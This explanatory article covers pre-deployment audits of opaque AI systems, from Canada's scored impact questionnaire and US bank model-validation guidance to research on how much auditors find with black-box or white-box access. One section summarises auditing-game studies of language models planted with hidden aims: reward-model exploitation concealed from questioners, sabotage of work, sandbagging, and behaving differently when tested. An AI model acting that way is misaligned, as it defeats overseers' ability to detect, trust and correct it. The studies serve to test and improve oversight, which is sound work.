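# Auditing opaque AI systems before deployment: risk reviews, documentation and accepted evidence

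## Opaque AI systems and the documents and tests used to judge them

An AI system is opaque when nobody can explain its outputs by inspecting its internals, because they are too complex, secret, or both. Banks use such systems to score borrowers, hospitals use them to read scans, and AI companies sell general-purpose models that their own engineers cannot fully explain. The decision to put a system into use is usually based on a pre-deployment review, a documented assessment of its risks before its release or first use. Since reviewers cannot judge an opaque system by inspecting its internals, they rely on tests of its behaviour and on documents about its development and intended use.

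### Where the opacity comes from

Take a bank that wants a computer model to score loan applications. The traditional kind is a weighted sum, which might look like this:

score = 600 + 0.5 × (income in thousands) − 40 × (missed payments)

With a linear credit-scoring model, a loan officer can see, for example, that each missed payment lowers the score by 40 points, whoever the applicant is. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, rates the interpretability of linear models as high in *Annexe 2*, its catalogue of algorithmic techniques, and notes that they suit credit scoring because they are simpler to oversee.

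Now suppose the bank switches to a neural network trained on a million past loans. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values, called parameters, until the model's predictions match what past borrowers did. Engineers can print out every parameter, but none of them stands for "missed payments", and there is no written rule to look up. A missed payment changes the score through a long chain of multiplications, by an amount that depends on everything else in the application.

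Secrecy can make even the weighted sum opaque. If a vendor treats the weights as a trade secret, the bank and the rejected applicant know no more about the system than they would about a neural network, although in this case disclosure would solve the problem. Vendors and lenders tend to argue that competitors would copy a disclosed formula and applicants would game it. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept these concerns but argue that they also mask self-serving behaviour by decision-makers. They would base the duty to disclose on how accurate a system's proxies are and how its errors are distributed, so a claim of secrecy would not by itself settle the matter.

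Many buyers, including banks, never receive the model itself. They send an application to the vendor's server and get a number back, without seeing the training data or the versions that failed, and sometimes without knowing that the vendor has replaced the model since last month. The contract determines what the buyer may see, and if it doesn't guarantee access, the vendor decides what to show. In the 2021 edition of its rules for automated decisions by federal departments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reserved the government's right to access and test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it.

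### What a reviewer can still examine

The model's behaviour is the most direct evidence. The reviewer can run the model on loans that were not used in training and whose outcomes the bank already knows. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should have defaulted. The reviewer can also check whether the errors fall more heavily on one age group or region, or compare the scores for pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. These tests do not require an explanation of the model, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to try.

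Some faults are easier to find by examining the training data than by testing the model. A bank learns whether a loan goes bad only if it made the loan, so its data leave out everyone it turned away. The model has to extrapolate from accepted borrowers when it assesses people like those the bank rejected. Testing on past loans will not expose this weakness, because the test loans leave out the same people.

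The development process leaves evidence too. Code, meeting notes and internal test results show how the builders defined "default" (for example, as ninety days late or as never repaid), what else they tried, and whether they tuned the model on the loans they later used to test it. The reviewer can interview the people responsible to find out who approved the model and whether that person had the authority to reject it. Once the model is running, records of its use show each score, the version that produced it, and the cases in which a loan officer overruled it. Before launch, such records exist only if the bank has run a pilot or another lender has shared its experience.

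### The documents

Most of the documents that reviewers now expect are recent. The datasheet comes first in a system's life. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018, modelling it on the sheets that accompany electronic components. It describes what a dataset contains, why and how someone collected it, and which uses suit it. In the bank's case, a good datasheet would disclose that rejected applicants are missing. When training ends, the developer can write a model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019. It briefly states what a model is for and how well it performs, with results broken down by group and by condition. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues built such documents into an internal audit procedure, in which a company's own auditors follow a system through development and collect the paperwork at each stage before release.

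An impact assessment focuses on the people a system will affect, and it can start before there is a model to test. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a version for public agencies to help affected communities examine the claims made about a system and judge where, or whether, its use was acceptable. The institute observed that governments were also struggling to assess the systems they used. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes impact assessments from audits, which check a system against stated criteria and end in a recorded finding. The boundary between the two has remained loose. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* calls the idea of impact assessment compelling but says that the term covers a range of processes and that nobody has settled what counts as an impact or who decides.

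A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous a model is and why that level of danger is acceptable. AI companies write them for their most capable general-purpose models; a loan scorer would rarely have one. Technical documentation, or the technical file, is much broader and covers how the developer built, trained, tested and controlled the system. The developer keeps it for reviewers and regulators, and European Union law specifies what it must contain. A log, or audit trail, is a set of time-stamped records of versions, tests, decisions and outputs that an investigator can later use to reconstruct events. If an applicant complains in March about a loan refused in October, the bank can use the log to find out which version of the model it used.

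### Canada's scored questionnaire

In Canada, a federal department that wants software to make or support an administrative decision must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored online questionnaire. The department must complete it at the start of design and again before the system goes live, and must publish the final result. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the version current in May 2026 has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77.

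The risk answers add up to a raw impact score. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of their maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score; below that threshold it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level:

- Level I (little or no impact): up to 25%
- Level II (moderate): 26% to 50%
- Level III (high): 51% to 75%
- Level IV (very high): 76% and above

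The level then determines the department's duties, including how much outside review the system needs and how much humans must take part in its decisions.

The questionnaire adds points for opacity through two questions, one on whether the algorithm will be a trade secret and one on whether its process will be difficult to interpret or explain. In the earlier edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, these two questions made up the whole algorithm area and carried 6 of the 126 total points. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which gives the wording for a revision that took effect that June, keeps both and adds new questions on matters such as whether the system continues to learn in use. The algorithm area now has nine questions and 15 points. The Secretariat's description gives only the totals for each area,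 not the current weight of each opacity question. Even the full 15 points are about 9% of the maximum, compared with 55 points for data and 52 for impact. A secret, hard-to-interpret model with trivial consequences will therefore stay at a low level, which seems right.

Published assessments show that a few points can still make a large difference. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers the Secretariat's own pilot of an automated interview scorer from the vendor Knockri. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits so that staff can close the ones that would change nothing. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* scores an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases. All three assessments used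 the older scale.

| System | Raw score (max. 126) | Mitigation (max. 46) | Final score | Share of maximum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview scorer | 33 | 37 | 28 | 22% | I |
| Benefits triage | 30 | 29 | 30 | 24% | I |
| Pay assistant | 54 | 38 | 46 | 37% | II |

Knockri's algorithm is a trade secret, which added 3 points to the project's raw score. The Secretariat took another 4 points for buying from outside, because a third party had collected the training data. A department using its own data takes 1. Departments earn mitigation points largely for good records, for example 2 points if the audit trail identifies the exact version behind each decision and 1 if staff log every human override. The interview scorer earned 37 of 46 mitigation points, or 80.4%, which qualified it for a deduction that kept the project at Level I. With one point fewer, it would have lost the deduction,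 and its 33 raw points, 26% of the maximum, would have put it in Level II.

The benefits model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its department answered "No" to the question about difficulty of interpretation, which added no points to the score. Further down the same form, it also answered "No" to whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions when required, which is hard to reconcile with the first answer. The two opacity questions carried 6 points, 3 for trade secrecy and 3 for interpretation, so a "Yes" on interpretation would have brought the total to 33 and the model to Level II. The stakes were modest, since the worst case was a claimant missing an increase. The department reported that the model was right about 90% of the time when it identified claims with no change, and staff were to spot-check a random sample of those claims.

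A department that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This matters especially for bought-in systems, because a product can look safer when its vendor reveals less. The 2025 wording softens the rule slightly by adding an "Unsure" option, with a required explanation, to two questions about training data. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, which counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, warns against reducing risk to a number, and the two Level I cases support that warning.

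### Who reviews, and what they may see

The department fills in the questionnaire about its own project, so this is a first-party review, in which an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party review, the examiner has a contract with the organisation, such as a customer inspecting a supplier or a consultant paid by the developer. A third-party reviewer, such as a regulator, a journalist or an independent academic, has no such contract. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* groups second- and third-party audits together as external. This grouping hides a practical difference, because a consultant who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

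Canada requires a peer review from Level II upwards, and the reviewers' first task is to check the answers on the form. The benefits model and the interview scorer did not get this check, because the answers in question kept them at Level I. The remaining safeguard is publication, and anyone who reads the benefits form can see its contradiction. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), Levels II and III need at least one expert and Level IV at least two, normally with five years' experience. The Secretariat lists payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest and advises departments to be wary of reviewing each other's work in exchange. Even so, reviewers often come from elsewhere in government. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, for instance, describes a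 review of the immigration department's software by data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. They worked outside the immigration department but had the same ultimate employer, so they don't fit clearly into any category of the three-way scheme.

Reviewers also differ in what they examine. An audit of a model tests, for instance, whether the loan scorer's predictions are accurate. An audit of an organisation tests whether people follow their own procedures, such as the monthly checks the bank promised to run. A bank can pass either audit and fail the other. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, wanted audits to be able to validate governance controls as well as claims about performance and limitations. It recommended mandatory audits for high-risk systems, although those who had sent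 it comments disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on criteria for them. Some feared "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is.

Any auditor's findings depend on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and observe its outputs, as the bank does when it queries the vendor's server. White-box access also lets the auditor examine or modify the internals, such as the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes. Outside-the-box access covers information about development and use, including training data, code, internal tests and accounts from staff. An auditor may have one of these without the others. Canadian peer reviewers, for example, receive a large set of documents but get access to the model only "where possible". Researchers disagree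 about how much an auditor misses under each arrangement.

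## How much auditors find with different levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can run a system thousands of times and count the failures. The count is often zero, and how strongly that supports the company's claim that the system is safe depends mainly on the number of tests.

### What a clean test run proves

Let p be the chance that the system fails a single test. It passes with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n passes and no failures, the auditor looks for the highest failure rate that could still plausibly have produced such a clean run. By convention, "plausibly" means with a probability of at least 5%, so the highest rate is the one that solves

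(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect doctors are watching for. Drug-safety specialists use 3/n for the same purpose, including for subgroups of patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

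Suppose an AI company runs 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and none goes wrong. The failure rate is then probably below 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. To show that it is below one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure. A one-in-a-million failure has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily. The upper limit on the failure rate is higher for groups with fewer tests. If 60 of the 3,000 test conversations were in Welsh, the limit for Welsh speakers is 3/60, or 5%.

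These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way when tested, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a measure of how distinguishable audit conversations are from real ones. The tests must also be independent, so 3,000 variations on thirty questions do not count as 3,000 tests. The rule covers ordinary use, in which failures turn up by chance, but not an attacker who searches for the one input in a million that works.

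### The argument for more access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists five limitations of testing a system only from outside. One is that testers try only the inputs they expect to matter, so they tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and backdoors (faults that appear only in response to a particular trigger). The choice of inputs can also make the results misleading. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw, and a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

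The other limitations concern diagnosis. An outside tester can't examine the parts of a system separately, so they can't tell whether a chatbot gives only harmless answers because the model is harmless or because a filter catches the harmful ones. Auditors who try to explain a decision from inputs and outputs alone often get its cause wrong, and a language model's explanation of its own answer tends not to match the process that produced it. Outside testing also gives the developer little help with repairs beyond a list of failed examples, and training on those may not remove the cause.

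Casper and colleagues set out which techniques each kind of access makes possible:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test sets; write attacks by hand; try attacks that worked on other models |
| Grey-box (some internal information) | For example, use the model's output probabilities to guide attacks |
| White-box | Calculate attacks from the weights; attack or interpret the internal activations; train the model further |
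| Outside-the-box | Review methods, training data and source code; design tests that complement the developer's own |

White-box access mainly helps auditors search for failures. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output and move step by step towards a failure. Without them, the auditor has to guess or estimate the same information from many queries. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 began as white-box attacks on open models. Developers also train models to withhold dangerous knowledge, and an auditor who can train the model a little further can check whether the knowledge is still there.

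White-box access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which outside testing can do only statistically, through the rule of three. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users' political views. Testers can collect conversations in which it doesn't. It would be stronger evidence if an auditor could show that the model's internal activations contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal, because the model would then have nothing to base the flattery on. In 2024 this was partly a hope, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

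Outside-the-box access can reveal faults that no reasonable number of queries would expose. For example, researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Developers worry that auditors will leak weights or trade secrets. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers or work on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. When they wrote, the known outside audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and a few documents such as model cards. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

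### A commercial auditor's reply

Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She called all five limitations wrong, although she argued that three of them are real but don't matter. She wrote that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that engineers should find out where. An auditor who also sold repairs, she argued, would have an incentive to find repairable problems. She didn't care how a system reasoned if it consistently passed a good set of discrimination tests, and she thought that "explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense".

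Asked about coverage, O'Neil said her company uses all the historical data it can get from the audited company or a regulator, rather than inventing test inputs, and examines how the system treated actual people. This is a good answer for a system with a history, but it makes her audits less black-box than the title suggests. Casper and colleagues would count at least some records of past decisions as outside-the-box access, which an auditor with only black-box access would not have.

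O'Neil is right about questions where somebody can name the harm in advance and data exist on the people affected. For example, reading the weights would add little to a test of whether a hospital's software gives Black patients less help than equally sick white patients. Her approach is weaker before release, when no records of use exist, and for general-purpose models, where the worst outcome may depend on a request that nobody has made yet. Casper and colleagues are right about those cases, and they are also right that whoever repairs a fault needs deeper access, even if that person isn't the auditor.

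*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests produce evidence about the specific system under review, work on any type of model, and can be run before the system has harmed anyone. Black-box access also carries less risk than stronger forms of access.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) supports O'Neil on well-defined questions. Liu and Yang trained small neural networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They trained one network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients. Then they asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to find groups whose predicted risk did not fit their other characteristics. When the model could run calculations, it found the affected group in all six attempts. In a related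 task, it had to recover relationships that Liu and Yang had planted in networks of up to 38,401 weights. With the calculation tool, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, and it did as well with predictions alone as with the weights on the networks where they tested both. Without the tool, its reading of the weights became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

For some faults, the weights alone may be enough. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra picked out a small language model that someone had poisoned during training in all ten attempts, using only the printed weights and without running any code. However, the model was told what kind of fault to look for, and an ordinary script also did well at the task. The networks were also tiny compared with a chatbot, which has billions of weights.

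### The hidden-objective experiment

In a real audit, nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known game.

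Marks and colleagues planted a hidden aim in a model. They trained it to exploit quirks in reward models, which companies use to train chatbots, and to hide that it was doing so. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers in place of human raters, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. If the reward model has a quirk, such as preferring answers that end with a film recommendation, the chatbot can get a higher score without giving a better answer.

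*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages. The model first learned from synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary decimal places or encouragement to vote. Marks and colleagues then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model act on some of these biases and conceal its aim. If the model also exploited the biases held out of this stage, it had probably acquired a general aim rather than a collection of habits. One supposed bias was that reward models gave extremely low scores to any answer that acknowledged flaws in the training process, which made concealment part of the aim itself.

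Four teams of researchers investigated the model, and three found the hidden aim. Marks and colleagues also measured how often particular questioning techniques drew out information about the biases. Such information appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4% when it continued a text that described an assistant in the third person. Both are black-box techniques, so the model's concealment was incomplete even without access to its internals. Marks and colleagues also examined those internals with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into features that people can often label.

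Four teams, three of which succeeded, are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps. Teams also differ in skill, and none can repeat the game once it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the aim in 13% of its attempts. It often settled on an early guess and stopped looking elsewhere. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data mattered most to success. This supports Casper and colleagues, because the former require white-box access and the latter requires outside-the-box access. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents,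 so the rates may be higher than they would be on a new game.

The replication slightly strengthened the case against black-box testing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, and trained it against an automated interrogator until it almost never revealed the aim. The two questioning techniques that had worked on the original model failed almost completely. But a sparse autoencoder found a feature that was active when the model exploited its biases. The researchers did not run another auditing game, so they could not tell whether this feature would have led a team to the aim.

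### Later games and a benchmark

Testing auditing methods on a single hidden aim gives a narrow basis for judging them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with planted faults. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or cheating on programming tests, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses after each investigation. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

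With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best with black-box tools in which a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts for the target, reaching 58.0% with one that had the target continue raw text outside the chat format. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. One, which altered the target's activations to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. This happened because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

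This appears to contradict the earlier finding that interpretability was a key to success, but the agent's weakness partly explains the result. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now well behind the best, and it often failed to follow up good evidence. When it audited the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the same tool raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16, although the best black-box tool reached 15. The *AuditBench* results show that a weak auditor gains little from white-box access, though a more capable one might gain more.

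How a fault was trained into a model mattered as much as the agent's tools. Some models learned the fault from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. The researchers also used two methods to train models not to disclose their faults. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker method, which were the easiest, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger method, which were the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

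*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a white-box method that makes a model describe its own training. The researchers planted known behaviours in hundreds of versions of a model and trained one small add-on to its weights that made each version report its behaviour. When they attached the add-on to models it had not been trained on, the agent succeeded on 59% of *AuditBench* attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. The margin may be smaller, because the current version of *AuditBench* lists its best black-box tool at 58%.

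Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on the replica of the hidden-objective model. With the add-on, the replica's answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never stated that the model was aiming for high reward-model scores. An auditor would still have had to work out that aim from the behaviours.

A game from January 2026 was closer to a company's actual pre-release review. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. They did not train the saboteurs to evade an audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly,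 with more than 97% confidence for each saboteur.

The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many with milder misbehaviour, hid that evidence. The human found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The tests also had to resemble Anthropic's internal work, because the saboteurs behaved almost normally on most unrelated tasks. An outside auditor who didn't know what that work looked like could easily have written the wrong tests.

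Models that hide abilities are harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors could not reliably identify them.

### What a planted flaw can show

When researchers plant flaws in a model, they know what an audit should find, so they can count misses and false alarms, which they can't do for a real model. A method that misses a planted flaw should not reassure anyone about similar flaws that arose by accident. Success is harder to interpret. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that planting a behaviour with brief extra training changes a small and recognisable part of the model, so natural flaws, which may be spread more widely, could be harder to find. Teams in an auditing game may also search harder than a real auditor would, because they have good reason to think there is something to find.

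A natural fault may also be easier to find than the planted ones in *AuditBench* if nothing in the model's training has taught it to conceal the fault. Nobody yet knows which planted faults most resemble those of future models, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recommend trying every tool on many kinds of target.

A rough calculation shows how much a clean audit should lower suspicion of a hidden fault at these detection rates. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault and uses a method that catches 58% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, that estimate should fall to about 4.5%. At the 22% detection rate for the hardest *AuditBench* models, it should fall only to about 8%. Both figures assume that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

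## Bank models: independent validation in the United States since 2011

American banks use models to score borrowers, price securities and decide how much capital to hold. Vendors supply many of these models without revealing how they work. Since 2011 bank supervisors have expected banks to document each model and have it validated, which means that people other than its builders check that it performs as intended for its stated use.

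The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The OCC had issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on validation in 2000. In April 2011 the two agencies set the pattern with broader guidance on how a bank builds, uses and governs its models. Bankers call this guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The detail is in the attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

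The agencies were concerned about errors in models and about banks using sound models for the wrong purpose, such as scoring mortgages with a model built for car loans. Validators can catch this misuse only if somebody has written down what the model is for.

### What SR 11-7 asked of a bank

Under SR 11-7, a bank kept an inventory of every model it used, was developing or had recently retired. Each entry gave the model's purpose, inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. One person or team maintained the inventory for the whole firm, because models that share the same data or mistaken assumption may go wrong together.

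Validators then judged whether the model's design made sense, which the agencies called conceptual soundness. The builders had to explain why they chose each variable and method, what data they used and which alternatives they compared, in enough detail for a newcomer to understand how the model works and where it might fail. Validators can question each weight in a linear loan-scoring model, but for a neural network they must rely more on the data, the choice of variables and the model's behaviour.

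Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Its best-known form, back-testing, makes this comparison over a period that the builders did not use in development. The agencies did not accept a test on loans held back from the original data as a substitute. Such loans usually come from the same years as the training data, so a model fitted to borrowers' behavior in a boom can predict them well and still do badly in the next recession.

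The agencies suggested judging the results against a range that allows for chance. Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default. The expected number of defaults is 100, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 9.7. If defaults are independent, the actual number should fall between 81 and 119 about 95% of the time. A bank that sees 130 defaults should look for a cause. For 200 borrowers, the range is 4 to 16 defaults, or 2% to 8%, so a model that predicts 5% when the true rate is 8% would pass more than half the time. Defaults also cluster in bad years, which widens the real range and weakens the test.

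The third part of validation, ongoing monitoring, begins when the model goes into use. Staff check that its input data are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also study loan officers' overrides. If the overrides consistently turn out better than the model's decisions, the model probably needs revision. The agencies wanted a review of every model at least once a year.

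The agencies called their guiding principle "effective challenge". People who challenge a model need an incentive to find its faults, the competence to find them and enough influence to get them fixed. The agencies did not think banks could rely on a model's users for this, since users seldom object to a result that benefits them. Validators should generally have no stake in the outcome, and banks could tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. To judge validators' influence, supervisors could check the record for whether the bank had ever changed a model, or how it used one, because of a validation.

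If validators found significant faults, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict it until the faults were fixed. If the faults were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model. Validators normally worked for the bank, so this was still a first-party review. SR 11-7 also called for the bank's internal auditors to check whether the validators were objective, competent and senior enough to be heard. Government examiners then reviewed the whole arrangement.

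### Validating a bought credit model

The agencies expected a bank to apply the same principles to a vendor's model as to its own, with some changes of method. This would apply, for example, to a bank buying a neural network that scores loan applications from a vendor that will not disclose its code or weights.

A bank buying a model starts by asking the vendor for developmental evidence. The vendor should explain the model's design and intended use, provide test results, and state where the model is likely to work badly. The bank also needs to know whose loans the model was trained on, because a model trained on borrowers across the country may suit a national credit-card lender but fail at a bank that lends mostly to farmers. On a strict reading of SR 11-7, a bank should not buy from a vendor that supplies none of this evidence. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, a department that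 can't get an answer from a vendor may get a lower risk score.

Since the validators can't read the code, Federal Reserve and OCC guidance directed them towards sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. In a sensitivity analysis, they might raise the applicant's income by 1% on each of 5,000 old applications and run them through the model again. The scores should hardly move. If 40 scores drop sharply, the model is unstable in places, and the validators can ask the vendor why. Changing several inputs at once may reveal interactions that single changes miss, and testing extreme values shows where the model stops giving sensible answers.

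For benchmarking, the validators score the same 5,000 applications with another model, perhaps the bank's old scorecard. If the results differ for 500 applicants, they read those files. The difference does not show which model is wrong, and the agencies warned against being too reassured when results match. Both models may make the same errors about rejected applicants.

The bank's own loan outcomes are the strongest evidence it can get. Before buying, it can run the model on loans from earlier years and compare the scores with whether the borrowers repaid. This back-test is valid only if the vendor did not train the model on those years, so the bank has to ask for the training dates. After launch, it may take two years or more for enough new loans to default to test the model. The agencies recommended using early-warning measures during that period, such as the share of new borrowers who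 miss a payment in their first three months.

The validators therefore have black-box access and some outside-the-box documents. This is close to the kind of audit Cathy O'Neil defends, and it suits credit scoring well. But it depends on the vendor's honesty about its data. The bank should also have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product or closes.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017, with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued it through Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also rescinded the 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new text keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is looser in many other respects.

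| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All banks under the two agencies, according to size and model use | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Meaning of "model" | Quantitative methods that use theory to turn data into estimates | Only "complex" methods of this kind |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before validation | When data are lacking, or under a temporary exception | In circumstances such as an urgent business need |
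| Vendor models | The bank should require developmental evidence | The bank should understand the design, data and performance |
| Remedies for serious faults | Include rejecting the model | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment |

Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes the new expectations for vendor models as "streamlined". The change may make little practical difference at a careful bank, because a bank can hardly understand a vendor's design and training data without asking for evidence. But a less careful bank can no longer cite a sentence that specifies what the vendor should provide.

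The definition of a model now excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as a rule that refuses anyone with three missed payments. A linear scorecard rests on statistics, but a bank might argue that it is not complex. A neural-network scorer is clearly covered. The agencies made a helpful change for this kind of model by acknowledging that validators may find it more practical to use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models than to assess a model's theory.

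The agencies said the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it has many complex models or activities beyond ordinary community banking. Each bank judges a model's importance by its purpose and by how heavily business decisions depend on it, whereas European Union law classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

The guidance is also non-binding. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they reserved the power to act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. So an examiner who objects to an unvalidated credit model has to connect the missing validation to one of those grounds.

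That connection may now be harder to make. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the notices in which examiners tell a bank to correct a problem. The OCC (2026) said it wanted to focus supervisors on the most significant risks and give banks more certainty. In October, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticising banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

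### Generative and agentic AI

The 2026 guidance covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The only reason the agencies gave was that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls.

In an October 2025 letter, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, asked the federal government to clarify how the existing guidance on models and vendors applied to AI (CBA, 2025). It also wanted the guidance to leave more room for innovation. Six months later the agencies loosened the guidance but left open how it applied to the newest AI systems.

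Because of this exclusion, the guidance does not cover a language model that reads loan applicants' bank statements and recommends whom to refuse. It does cover an ordinary statistical model that sorts the same applications, even if the two have equal influence on the decision. The OCC's examiner booklet, *Model Risk Management* (2021), had avoided this inconsistency by matching risk management to the function that the AI supports, whether or not the AI counted as a model. Bulletin 2026-13 rescinded the booklet along with the older guidance.

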